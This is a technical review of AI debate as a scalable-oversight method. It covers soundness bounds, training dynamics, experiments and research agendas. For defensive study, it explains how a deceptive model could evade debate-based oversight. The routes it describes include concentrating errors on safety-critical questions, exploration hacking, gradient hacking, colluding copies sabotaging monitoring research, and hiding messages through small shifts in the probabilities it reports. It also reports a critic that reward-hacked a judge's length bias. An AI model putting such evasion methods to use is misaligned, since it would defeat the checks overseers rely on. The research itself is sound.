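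Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy in their protocol. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time, so she can't do better with any other strategy. Bob follows the same sampling procedure whatever strategy she uses. Li and colleagues say training for a dominant-strategy equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in practice, but they report no training experiments.

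The term "dominant" fits Alice's strategy better than Bob's. Sampling guarantees Bob a minimum chance of catching her, but if he knows which of the 66 papers she has misrepresented, he does better by picking one of those.

Prover-estimator debate is also sound only on average across questions, whereas Li and colleagues' protocol is sound on each question. The difference matters most for an especially important question. Developers can repeat Li and colleagues' debate on that question until a wrong answer would almost certainly lose, but repeating a prover-estimator debate would not help if Alice consistently fools Bob on it.

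Li and colleagues' protocol does not need an average-case analysis. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed one was necessary for the same class of problems.

### The price of a lie

Even if a protocol's guarantee covers every question, a near-optimal debater may not be honest on every question. Take Li and colleagues' protocol with ρ = 4 and three levels, and suppose that people judge leaf questions perfectly and that Alice's score is her chance of winning. She scores 1 if she is honest and can score up to 63/64, or about 0.984, if she lies. A debater within an illustrative 0.02 of the best possible score could therefore be lying on every question.

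The general condition follows from the same reasoning. Let δ be the soundness gap, which is the least that a lie lowers Alice's expected score on a question. If she lies on a share λ of questions, her average score is at most 1 − λδ, whereas honesty would earn 1. If she can gain at most ε by becoming honest, then λδ ≤ ε, so

λ ≤ ε/δ.

When ε is as large as δ, this allows her to lie on every question. In the example, limiting lies to 1% of questions requires ε to be at most 0.01/64, or about 0.00016.

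Requiring Alice to win n independent debates on each question widens the gap by raising δ to 1 − (63/64)ⁿ, but the judge then has to answer up to n leaf questions. The table uses ε = 0.02 throughout.

| Debates per question | Minimum chance of catching a lie | Largest share of questions on which Alice may lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| 44 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 191 | 95% | 2.1% |

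Further repetition cannot bring the share below 2%, because Alice can lose at most her whole score for a question by lying on it. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would not help either if the debater's distance from the optimum grew by the same factor.

In this protocol, an ordinary program can do Bob's sampling. If Bob is also a trained model, he may fall up to ε short of his best reply, which lowers Alice's expected penalty for lying and doubles the bound to 2ε/δ.

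Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about approximate play that has the same form. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, and this reward takes the place of δ. Their bound also includes h, the reward an honest Alice loses on questions where she lacks a suitable argument, and η, the extra reward a dishonest Alice can get because Bob's computing power is limited. In the notation used here,

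λ ≤ ρ^(d+1) × (2ε + h + η).

For ρ = 4 and three levels, the multiplier is 256. To guarantee that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong, the theorem requires each debater to be within about 0.00004 of its best reply. Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim on all but one in 25,600 questions, and her arguments must be stable just as often. Bob's circuit grows with 1/η², so halving the permitted error rate makes it about four times as large.

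These requirements are strict, but a cruder protocol would be worse. Suppose Alice hides one flaw, and Bob picks one of ten subclaims at random at each of three levels. On average, he finds the flaw in only one of every 1,000 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training is inefficient when Bob finds flaws this rarely, because Alice's lies would almost always go unpunished.

Different payoffs might change debaters' incentives. Irving and colleagues note that when only winning counts, a debater who expects to lose benefits from making the result less predictable, much as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. The debater might search for a subtle but valid argument or try to mislead the judge. A graded score between −1 and 1 would discourage gambles that lower the expected score, but the judge would have to provide more information.

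*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes giving a debater 1 point for a convincing refutation and deducting 2 if the opponent then refutes it. A false refutation raises a debater's expected score only if the opponent exposes it less than half the time, and a debater caught in a lie can do better by conceding. However, the game may have dishonest equilibria as well as an honest one. After a discussion in the comments, the author acknowledged that the essay gives little reason to prefer these payoffs to zero-sum ones.

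### Deeper debates and unequal debaters

The soundness gap shrinks quickly as debates get deeper. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, a debate is guaranteed to catch a lie with a probability of only about one in a million. Limiting lies to 1% of questions would then require an ε of about 10⁻⁸.

An honest debater is also more likely to lose through a mistake when the debate is deeper. Suppose an honest Alice gets a few subclaims wrong, so that Bob has a 1% chance of picking one of her mistakes at each level, and she loses the debate whenever he does. Over three levels, she loses about 3% of debates. A skilled liar might lose only 1.6%. Training could then favor lying even though the theorem is correct, because the theorem assumes that an honest Alice makes no mistakes.

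Unequal skill causes a different problem, because an equilibrium depends on what each debater can do. A weak Bob can play as well as he is able and still miss most lies. If he finds the flawed subclaim half as often as he should at each of three levels, his chance of catching Alice falls from 1/64 to 1/512. Both debaters may be unable to improve, so ε could be tiny.

Using the same model for both roles helps match their skill, but one role may still have an advantage. Irving and colleagues measured this in an experiment with images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Two search programs saw an image and took turns revealing six pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one.

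The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 90.4% of debates if it moved second and 87.4% if it moved first. When the liar could adapt its claim during the debate, these figures fell to 81.5% and 67.4%. Move order therefore mattered much more when the liar could adapt.

Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters speak simultaneously, or playing each debate in both orders and judging the two debates together. They also suggest giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as Go does for the second player.

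### Which questions fail

A limit on the share of wrong answers does not determine which answers are wrong. UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats failures as random, but the worst case for safety is a capable model that chooses where to fail.

The MNIST experiment shows a mild form of this. When the judge was shown random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly across the digits. In the debates, successful lies were concentrated on false claims that the image showed an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels containing ink, so the honest program could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have a line. Searching for winning moves was enough to concentrate the errors where the judge was weakest.

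A model with a harmful goal could choose which questions to get wrong. Suppose it answers 100,000 questions, of which 100 determine whether a safety measure works. If it made errors at random on 1% of all questions, it would get about one of those 100 wrong. A model that recognized the critical questions could get all 100 wrong and everything else right, for an overall error rate of only 0.1%. If it had a 1/64 chance of losing each time it lied, these lies would lower its average score by about 0.000016.

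### Low stakes and averaging

Buhl and colleagues respond by restricting the system to low-stakes settings. They use Christiano's definition, in which a setting is low-stakes if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

An agent with a low average error rate can still commit sabotage if its errors are concentrated in a few runs. In the earlier example, an agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. Over 100 runs, the agent makes about 1,000 errors. If they are random, a run with 50 errors is practically impossible. But the same average allows the agent to make 50 errors in each of 20 runs and none in the others. Without an assumption about where errors fall, the error rate guarantees only that at most 20% of runs contain enough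 errors for sabotage. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would require an error rate of one in 200,000 actions.

Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre between runs to prevent coordination, but they acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. For example, every copy could follow a policy of sabotaging only research on monitoring. Retraining would discourage this policy if debate caught the errors, but the main worry is errors that debate cannot catch.

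The sketch also requires the agent's final paper to pass n debates. Per-question soundness would strengthen this check. If each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false paper, there is at least a 99% chance that one or more of 293 independent debates would expose it, provided people judge the leaf questions correctly.

UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response is decisive. If nine answers are independently wrong 1% of the time, their majority is wrong about once in 80 million cases. But if a model is deliberately deceptive on a particular question, all nine answers may be false. UK AISI presents averaging as a simple approach and says high-stakes use requires more robust ones.

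For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues propose generating many candidate actions and using debate to screen them before the agent acts. They expect this to solve only part of the problem. They also think human judgment may be more reliable where mistakes would be more serious, but they offer no evidence for this.

### What a win rate reveals

When one model plays both sides, its overall win rate is 50% however well it plays. A debater's score is more informative when theory predicts what an honest debater should earn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say developers can use the average payoff of Alice, the prover, to check whether prover-estimator training has succeeded. If it has, her payoff should be close to 1/ρ^(d+1). This check works only if Bob, the estimator, plays close to his best response, since a weak Bob could let a dishonest Alice earn just as much.

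Li and colleagues' protocol allows a more direct check. With ρ = 4, three levels and a perfect judge, Alice never loses if she is honest, and she loses at least one time in 64 if her answer is wrong. The share of wrong answers is therefore at most 64 times the share of debates she loses. If she loses 0.1% of debates, she is wrong on at most 6.4% of questions. If she lost none of about 19,200 debates on separate random questions, we could say with 95% confidence that she is wrong on at most 1%.

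Developers can run this check without knowing ε, but they need very accurate judges. If judges are wrong about 1% of leaf questions, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates, and the check can show only that she is wrong on at most 64% of questions. Second opinions would help if the judges' errors are independent. The result also applies only to questions like those in the test, so a model that recognizes tests could still lie elsewhere.

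When theory provides no honest score for comparison, developers can keep Alice fixed and train Bob further, which Buhl and colleagues suggest as a test for exploration hacking. If Alice's reward falls substantially, Bob had room to improve and the debaters were not near equilibrium. Even if it doesn't, a better training method might still let Bob find a weakness in Alice's play.

Sudden changes in win rates can also be a warning. Irving and colleagues suggest that if a debater starts to win every time it moves first, it may have learned to manipulate the judge. Developers might catch this during training, but not if the first successful manipulation lets the system escape their control.

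## Whether training produces the behaviour the theorems describe

The theorems show that winning honest strategies exist, but training still has to find them. Go also has an optimal strategy, and nobody knows what it is. Buhl and colleagues offer only what they call weak evidence that training could reach the equilibrium they need. Their evidence is that a computer can quickly solve a Stackelberg game whose strategies all fit in a table, but no table could list every possible argument. They also suspect that training could be slow, because turning the patterns a model has learned into step-by-step arguments could require enormous trees of subclaims.

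Lechner and colleagues object that debate theory treats AI systems as superior to people mainly in computing power. They think it unlikely that any physical machine will efficiently solve the hardest cases of even NP problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to do so, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. If AI systems' advantage over people comes from learning, a theory of debate has to explain what debaters learn.

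### Debate as a repeated game

One approach treats training as a game that the debaters play many times. A player's regret is the total reward that the best single strategy, in hindsight, would have earned over those games, minus the total the player earned. If both players of a zero-sum game drive their regret per game toward zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium, even if neither knows the other's strategy.

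Standard methods keep a score for each strategy, which is infeasible when a debater can make any 1,000-bit statement and so has N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ options. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid keeping these scores in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* by assuming an optimization oracle, which instantly returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

Always playing the best reply is not enough, because it is predictable. In the earlier code-review game, suppose Alice always hides her bug where Bob has looked less often. Bob can anticipate this and find every bug, although Alice would have escaped about half the time by sticking to one place. Chen and colleagues therefore use an oracle that adds random noise to the rewards before choosing. Regret then grows no faster than

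√(T ln N).

For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is only 693. Ignoring constant factors, average regret falls to 0.02 after about 1.7 million debates. In the previous section's example, with ρ = 4 and three levels, debaters had to be within about 0.00016 of their best replies to limit lies to 1% of questions. Getting that close would take about 27 billion debates.

This result relies mostly on an oracle that finds the best reply to all of an opponent's past arguments. The theorem counts finding that reply as a single step, although it is close to what training is supposed to achieve. Lechner and colleagues point out that the model also fixes the payoffs in advance, so the debaters never have to learn how the judge decides, and that it assumes the equilibrium answer is correct.

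The guarantee also covers only average play over training. Alice could keep moving her bug while Bob keeps chasing it, without either settling on a fixed strategy. Developers who released the last version of each debater therefore could not rely on the theorem. To use it, they would have to pick a saved version from a random point in training for each question.

Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps debate, using 100 reading-comprehension questions and GPT-3.5 as both debaters and as a judge who could not see the text. They added noise to the judge's scores, let the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. When they did both, the judge was right more often than in a control condition (p = 0.045 on a one-tailed test). This evidence is weak because they tried three variants. The experiment also does not test the theorem, because they did not train the debaters and held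 only one short debate per question.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) makes a stronger assumption, that a small unknown set of r strategies earns more than all the others whatever the opponent does. Its algorithm keeps a list of strategies and repeatedly adds the oracle's best replies. These all belong to the good set, so the list stays short. The resulting bound on swap regret depends on r and not on N. Swap regret is stricter than ordinary regret and measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one strategy with another wherever it was used. Low ordinary regret is enough to reach equilibrium in a zero-sum debate, so the stricter measure matters mainly for debates with other payoffs.

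Buzaglo and colleagues have in mind sets such as grammatical sentences, and a debater could plausibly learn to avoid gibberish this way. Honest arguments do not fit the assumption. In the code-review game, Alice earns more by hiding a bug than she would with sound code whenever Bob looks in the wrong place. Bob would be unnecessary if honest arguments earned more against every possible opponent.

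### Learning from an unknown judge

Lechner and colleagues drop the assumption that the debaters know how the judge decides. The debaters instead know a class of possible judges that includes the real one. In each round, Alice answers a new question, the two debaters argue, and they learn the verdict but not the correct answer. The aim is for Alice to give as few wrong answers as possible.

The outcome of training can depend on what the debaters try to optimize. In one example, the same yes-or-no question is debated every round, and Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If she uses the strong argument, the judge reaches the correct verdict whatever Bob does. If she uses the weak one, the judge adopts Bob's answer. Neither debater knows at first which answer is right or which argument is strong.

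Suppose Bob minimizes the number of debates he could lose in the worst case. In the worst case, Alice is right and uses the strong argument every time, so Bob loses every debate whatever he does, and all his strategies are equally good by this measure. One of them is to always agree with Alice. If she starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens one time in four, his agreement lets her win, and she repeats her mistake forever. On average, she is therefore wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

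Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided. Bob then always contradicts Alice, who drops each combination that loses and makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. They prove more generally that Alice's mistakes never outnumber the two debaters' avoidable losses. The example is mainly a warning about which objective to use in a proof. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards Bob for the debates he wins, so here it would probably teach him to contradict Alice.

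Even with the better objective, opposing debaters can fail to learn. Lechner and colleagues construct a case with one special question, whose answer the judge reveals in any debate about it, and infinitely many other questions. The answer to all the others is no, but for each one, only one of two arguments lets Alice defend that answer securely, and the right argument varies without any pattern. If Bob always objects, she loses half of these debates however well she plays, so the best she can guarantee is to lose at most half of all debates.

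This guarantee is loose enough to allow avoidable mistakes. Alice could meet it while answering the special question at random every time, even though she could have learned the answer from one verdict. If only the special question comes up, she is wrong half the time, whereas debaters who cooperate to find the right answers make at most one mistake.

An opposing Alice who repeated whatever answer had last won would also learn the special question immediately. The theorem shows that optimal worst-case play does not guarantee learning, without showing that adversarial training must fail.

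For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension, d, as the largest number of mistakes that an unfavorable sequence of questions can force on the best possible deterministic learner when the judge never errs. They suggest that developers explore cooperative training. But debate includes Bob because Alice may not want the right answer, and cooperative training removes that safeguard. Two cooperating copies of a model with a harmful goal could choose arguments that mislead the judge.

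### When some verdicts are wrong

Their results on faulty judges apply to cooperating debaters and are more worrying. Suppose k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for k wrong ones, a good method makes at most

k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes, where L measures how hard the problem is with perfect feedback. As training continues, the error rate approaches the rate of bad feedback. In debate, some classes of judge force every learner to make on the order of dk mistakes. A randomized strategy limits the expected number to 16dk for any class.

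Consider an example with 100,000 debates, 1,000 wrong verdicts (k), and d and L both equal to 10. Ignoring constant factors, an ordinary learner would be wrong about 1.1% of the time, and a learner in one of the difficult debate classes about 10% of the time. The upper limit of 16dk is 160,000 mistakes, which is more than the number of debates, so it provides no guarantee in this case.

A simpler example shows how the damage occurs. Suppose the right answer is always yes or always no. On each question, each debater has two possible arguments, and the judge reaches the right verdict for three of the four combinations, but the debaters don't know which three. With no other errors, they can find the rule with fewer than nine expected mistakes. Now suppose that in a random third of rounds the judge favors the wrong answer whatever the debaters argue. The right answer then wins with probability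 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so a verdict is no better than a coin toss. The debaters are wrong in half of all rounds, or 1.5 times for every corrupted round.

This bears on Buhl and colleagues' expectation that random errors will average out. The corrupted rounds in the example are random, but where they occur they make up a third of rounds, and the error is always in the same direction. If the judge made the same kind of error in only 1% of rounds, the right answer would still win about 74% of the time and the debaters would soon learn the rule. Rare, evenly spread errors may therefore do little harm, while a period of bad judging early in training could do a lot of harm.

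### Strategies that training never sees

All these results assume debaters that try to earn reward, and exploration hacking breaks this assumption. If Bob uses a certain counterargument in one debate in 1,000, a million training debates will include about 1,000 chances to reward it. If he uses it once in a billion debates, it will probably never come up in training. His reward would level off, and from the outside this would look like an equilibrium.

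*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can resist reinforcement learning by underperforming selectively. Language models fine-tuned to do this resisted training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related ones. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. Neither result involves debate, and researchers deliberately taught the models in the first to resist, so how often trained debaters would do this is unknown.

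Buhl and colleagues need evidence against it to support their claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium. Besides training Bob further against a fixed Alice, they list several ideas:

- Train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Take many attempts from a trusted model and keep the best. If these beat the debater's own play, it has left reward unclaimed.
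- Use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to judge whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because of a failure to explore.
- Look for structure in the model's weights which suggests that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.
- Build models that explore selectively, as Jang and colleagues did, and measure which countermeasures work on them.

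The trusted-model test is the easiest to carry out, but it can reveal only strategies that the trusted model can find. A debater much stronger than any trusted model could hide strategies that the test would miss. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new methods that inspect the model's internals.

They see one advantage over other ways of looking for deception, which is that nobody has to define scheming, only determine whether the model is giving up reward. But they admit that treating exploration hacking as the main threat to convergence is "mostly a hunch". Training could also get stuck at a poor local optimum, and they have no good evidence against this. A very capable model could also use its knowledge of the training process to manipulate how its own weights change, which is called gradient hacking. They assume their system is not capable enough to do this.

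Another possible tool is a method for finding contexts in which a model behaves badly. *Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that behaves well in one situation but would put a backdoor in its code in a related one. The method would start from the first situation and produce the second. Applied to debate, it might find a prompt that makes Bob use the counterargument he has been avoiding, and developers could then train on it. It could also supply training data that resembles deployment, which might help in high-stakes settings where correction would come too late.

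Stated this way, the problem is to find text that makes the model misbehave, which seems hard for very strong models. A sufficiently thorough search can make almost any model produce almost any output, often with a meaningless string of characters, but that proves little about how the model will behave in use, so a useful method has to find natural text. *ContextBench*, a 2026 benchmark for such methods, scores both how strongly a text triggers the target behaviour and how fluent it is. Existing methods struggled to achieve both, although two improved versions of one method balanced them well. This is progress on the search problem, but it does not yet provide a test for exploration hacking in debaters.

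### Retraining after release

To keep the error rate low in deployment, Buhl and colleagues rely on online training, the continued debate and retraining described earlier. They give a formula for the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system. Let D be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between retrainings, T the total number of decisions and ε′ the error rate that debate training permits. The loss is then at most on the order of

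Dk√T + Dε′T.

The first term comes from the delay before retraining, and the second from errors that debate does not correct. With a million decisions, retraining after every 100 and an error rate of 0.1%, the first term is 100,000D and the second is 1,000D, ignoring constant factors. Retraining after every decision would reduce the first term to 1,000D. At this scale, more frequent retraining would improve the guarantee far more than a better debate protocol would. But the second term grows faster with the number of decisions, and only a lower error rate can reduce it.

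The formula is a theoretical bound, and Buhl and colleagues cite no trial of online debate training. They leave open what should count as a single action inside the datacentre. They note that continued training may make the system more capable, in which case sabotage would take fewer bad actions than developers had calculated.

### Experiments with AI debaters and judges

Few experiments have trained models to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate copies of themselves and found that judges became more accurate. Buhl and colleagues count this as evidence only for cases where the debaters have information the judge lacks. By contrast, the unrestricted critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* learned to win by exploiting its judge's bias toward length rather than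 by being honest.

Other experiments test, without further training the models, whether debate helps a weaker judge reach accurate verdicts. This matters for training because each wrong verdict rewards the wrong behaviour. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate helped little or not at all in that study when the judge could see all the relevant information.

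Elasky and colleagues looked for when it does help. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, all with answers that a computer can check. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another decided whether to agree. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The weaker judge saw the problem and the solution in both conditions. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The percentages show how often each model solves the problems alone.

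| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
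| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

A large gap in ability between debater and judge did not guarantee a benefit. Debate did not help the third pair, which had a wider gap than the first. Only the three successful pairs had both a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and a judge that checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarizing them. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. In the successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

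Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from the shortest possible debate, in which Alice makes a claim and Bob replies once. In theory, the largest gains come from longer debates, but this experiment gives no evidence of them. It also doesn't show whether the critic would stay reliable if training rewarded it for winning.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compare debate with a cooperative method. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation, 49.2% after debate, and 57.0% when the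 two models wrote their arguments without seeing each other's.

The debate result counts against the central claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute. When one debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, judges did about as well as chance. However, nobody had trained the debaters, and the judges had to assess whole arguments about graduate-level science instead of a simple leaf question. Debate also did slightly better than cooperation in a follow-up test with stronger judges.

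When the models cooperated, they agreed at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so accuracy depended almost entirely on which answer they settled on. A judge who always believed Claude Sonnet 4 in the first pair and Kimi K2 Thinking in the second would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with cooperation.

Jiang and colleagues assume the models are trying to find the truth, and warn of "agreement traps", in which both models accept a wrong answer. They did not train any models either, so their experiment does not test Lechner and colleagues' claim that cooperating debaters learn faster. A test of that claim would train opposing and cooperating pairs with the same imperfect judge and count their wrong answers on new questions.

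### What winning leaves open

Even if training succeeds and the debaters win by giving correct answers, they may not be honest. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers, but a model that sincerely reports its best guess may be wrong. A model can also lie and be counted as correct, because the theorems define correctness by the human oracle's answers. For example, a model that knows a software library does not sort its results, but also knows that most reviewers believe it does, wins by agreeing with the reviewers.

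A system can also pursue a hidden aim without saying anything false. If a research plan involves 20 independent choices between two equally sound options, there are about a million sound plans. Any of them would pass a debate about soundness, so the agent could pick the one that most delays work on monitoring. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, lists Pfau and Irving's proposal, unexploitable search, which aims at "blocking malicious use of free parameters", the choices that a task leaves open. Buhl and colleagues hope it will help with errors that are harmless one at a time but harmful together. For now, they rely partly on debating each action the agent takes while preparing a paper, which they expect to reduce the risk only somewhat.

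*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) measures how much freedom of this kind remains in doubly-efficient debate. In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can establish that it is while choosing evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance as the cause, which the debaters were not asked to settle.

In the formal version, Bob can object only to noticeable errors in the probabilities Alice reports, so she can signal one thing by raising every report slightly and another by lowering every report slightly. K measures the protocol's sensitivity to human answers. When K is 1, shifts of just under 0.04 percentage points barely affect her chance of winning. The information she conveys grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. Ignoring constant factors, about six million steps are enough to reveal the answer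 to a hidden yes-or-no question.

This result concerns hidden information rather than harm, since the hidden message could be true and a human reader might never notice it. The result could still matter for the safety case, which rests on the assumption that separate runs cannot coordinate. If developers kept debate transcripts and trained on them, one run could leave signals for another.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object when Alice's reports err in the same direction over many steps. A window of 256 steps would be long enough to catch the shift in this example, and a debater who used the shift would then win less than 1% of the time. But the judge has to check every step in the window. The original proof requires roughly 20 million human answers for one step, so checking 256 steps would require about five billion. Alice could also raise her reports on even-numbered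 steps and lower them on odd ones, or the reverse, depending on the message. Her average error would then be close to zero, so the new check would not catch her.

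## How research groups rank the problems

Researchers have not fully satisfied any of the conditions for reliable debate, so each group has to decide which to work on first. UK AISI has published the most explicit priorities. Other groups mostly show theirs through the open problems they list at the end of their papers.

### UK AISI and the gaps in a safety case

UK AISI's alignment team published its agenda in May 2025. The team starts from a proposed method, such as debate, and drafts the safety case a developer would need before relying on the method. Where the draft lacks an argument or evidence, the team tries to state the gap as a problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory. It then finds and funds specialists in that field who do not yet work on alignment.

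The team worries that researchers will otherwise choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that a safety case depends on. It thinks specialists can work on most of its problems in parallel without knowing the whole safety case. It estimates that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

The team's first goal is honesty, because many of the ways an AI system could do great harm involve deception. People could ask an honest system whether a plan is dangerous and use it for other alignment research with less fear of sabotage. The team also considers honesty easier to define than most aspects of alignment. Debate is one route to honesty. The team also names the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal.

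The debate safety case led the team to four priorities:

- better protocols, above all against obfuscated arguments;
- protection against systematic human error;
- ways to prevent exploration hacking;
- online training that keeps the system honest after release.

In a reply to a comment, UK AISI added that exploration hacking now looked like a larger part of the problem. The institute found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

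The agenda also contains seven experimental problems and seven theoretical ones, plus a pointer to ARC's list. Two of the experiments are about exploration hacking. The others test prover-estimator debate, obfuscated arguments, stability, methods for collecting human judgments, and unexploitable search. The team admits that many of the problems are not yet concrete enough to work on. This limits a plan that relies on outsiders, who need a well-defined question more than insiders do.

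One commenter did not expect debate to work but still welcomed the list because many of the problems matter for other approaches, and UK AISI agreed that this overlap was important. For example, exploration hacking could undermine any method that uses reinforcement learning, whereas the size of Bob's circuit matters only for prover-estimator debate.

### The Alignment Project

In *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), UK AISI launched a fund of over £15 million for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said progress on alignment was too slow compared with AI development. The fund has since awarded its first 60 grants, and UK AISI and its partners have added £12 million, for a total of £27 million. OpenAI, one of the contributors, pledged $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI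 alignment*.

The Project's research areas include complexity theory, learning theory, reinforcement learning and cognitive science. In its list of complexity theory problems, AISI calls debate one of the most promising candidates for scalable oversight but considers every existing protocol inadequate in some way. The list has nine headings, and the first, on improving debate, contains ten subproblems. The headings on independent evidence, honesty and unexploitable search are also directly relevant to debate.

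Other headings cover topics that would matter even if researchers abandoned debate, including backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and prover-verifier games, in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a single powerful system. Under the last heading, AISI invites entirely new approaches because it is very uncertain whether existing ones will work.

The Project also asks for a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking. UK AISI's May list did not include this, and its specific problems on exploration hacking were all experiments.

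The Project's fund grew partly out of a safety case for debate, but at least one of its grants has led to a new protocol that is an alternative to debate. Chen and colleagues, all at MIT, acknowledge the Project's support for *How to Avoid Debate*, which replaces the two debaters with a single AI system.

Progress on the rest of the agenda has been uneven. Jang and colleagues have built models that hack their own exploration, as UK AISI wanted, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected the definition of stability. Researchers still have only Irving's unfinished protocol for systematic human error. UK AISI describes prover-estimator debate as untested in its cognitive science list, although testing it with people or current models was the first experiment on the May list.

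### Google DeepMind

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras lead Google DeepMind's theoretical work on debate. They wrote the papers on doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate with Irving, and Brown-Cohen also worked on Li and colleagues' protocol. Their main priority has been to remove unrealistic assumptions about debaters. Doubly-efficient debate removed the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, and prover-estimator debate removed the need for a fully written-out argument.

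Human time is a more recent concern. In their 2026 paper on the number of bits a judge must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts, and which protocols work in practice. They also ask how the number of queries changes when debaters have limited computing power, and whether a third debater would reduce it.

Another of their questions illustrates UK AISI's worry about theoretical appeal. Their upper bound is log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. Suppose someone proved that the judge needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits for some problem in P, where n is the length of the input. Then

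log₂ n + 6 ≤ log₂ s + 3, so s ≥ 8n.

The best comparable lower bound on circuit size is about 5n, so this proof would be a breakthrough in complexity theory. But for an input of a million bits, it would raise the known minimum only from 20 bits to 26, which would hardly matter to a human judge.

Google DeepMind's overall safety plan, published in April 2025, relies less on debate than UK AISI's safety case does. The plan treats debate as a form of amplified oversight, the company's term for scalable oversight. Google DeepMind would use amplified oversight and robust training to build an aligned model, and monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if it turned out to be misaligned.

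Google DeepMind also runs experiments. Kenton and colleagues published a study of weak judges in 2024. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they followed it in 2026 with the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

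The open questions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* are mostly about learning. The researchers cannot yet explain why debate keeps the judge's performance stable, or why accuracy levels off below that of models trained on automatically verified answers. They also found that learning to convince the judge of the right solution was much harder for a critic than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. Their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so people who oversee much stronger systems may face different problems.

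### University researchers

Lechner and colleagues, from the Vector Institute, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and McMaster and York universities, want research on scalable oversight to centre on learning. They think earlier work neglected learning, and describe only two papers, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* and *The Hidden Game Problem*, as close to their own.

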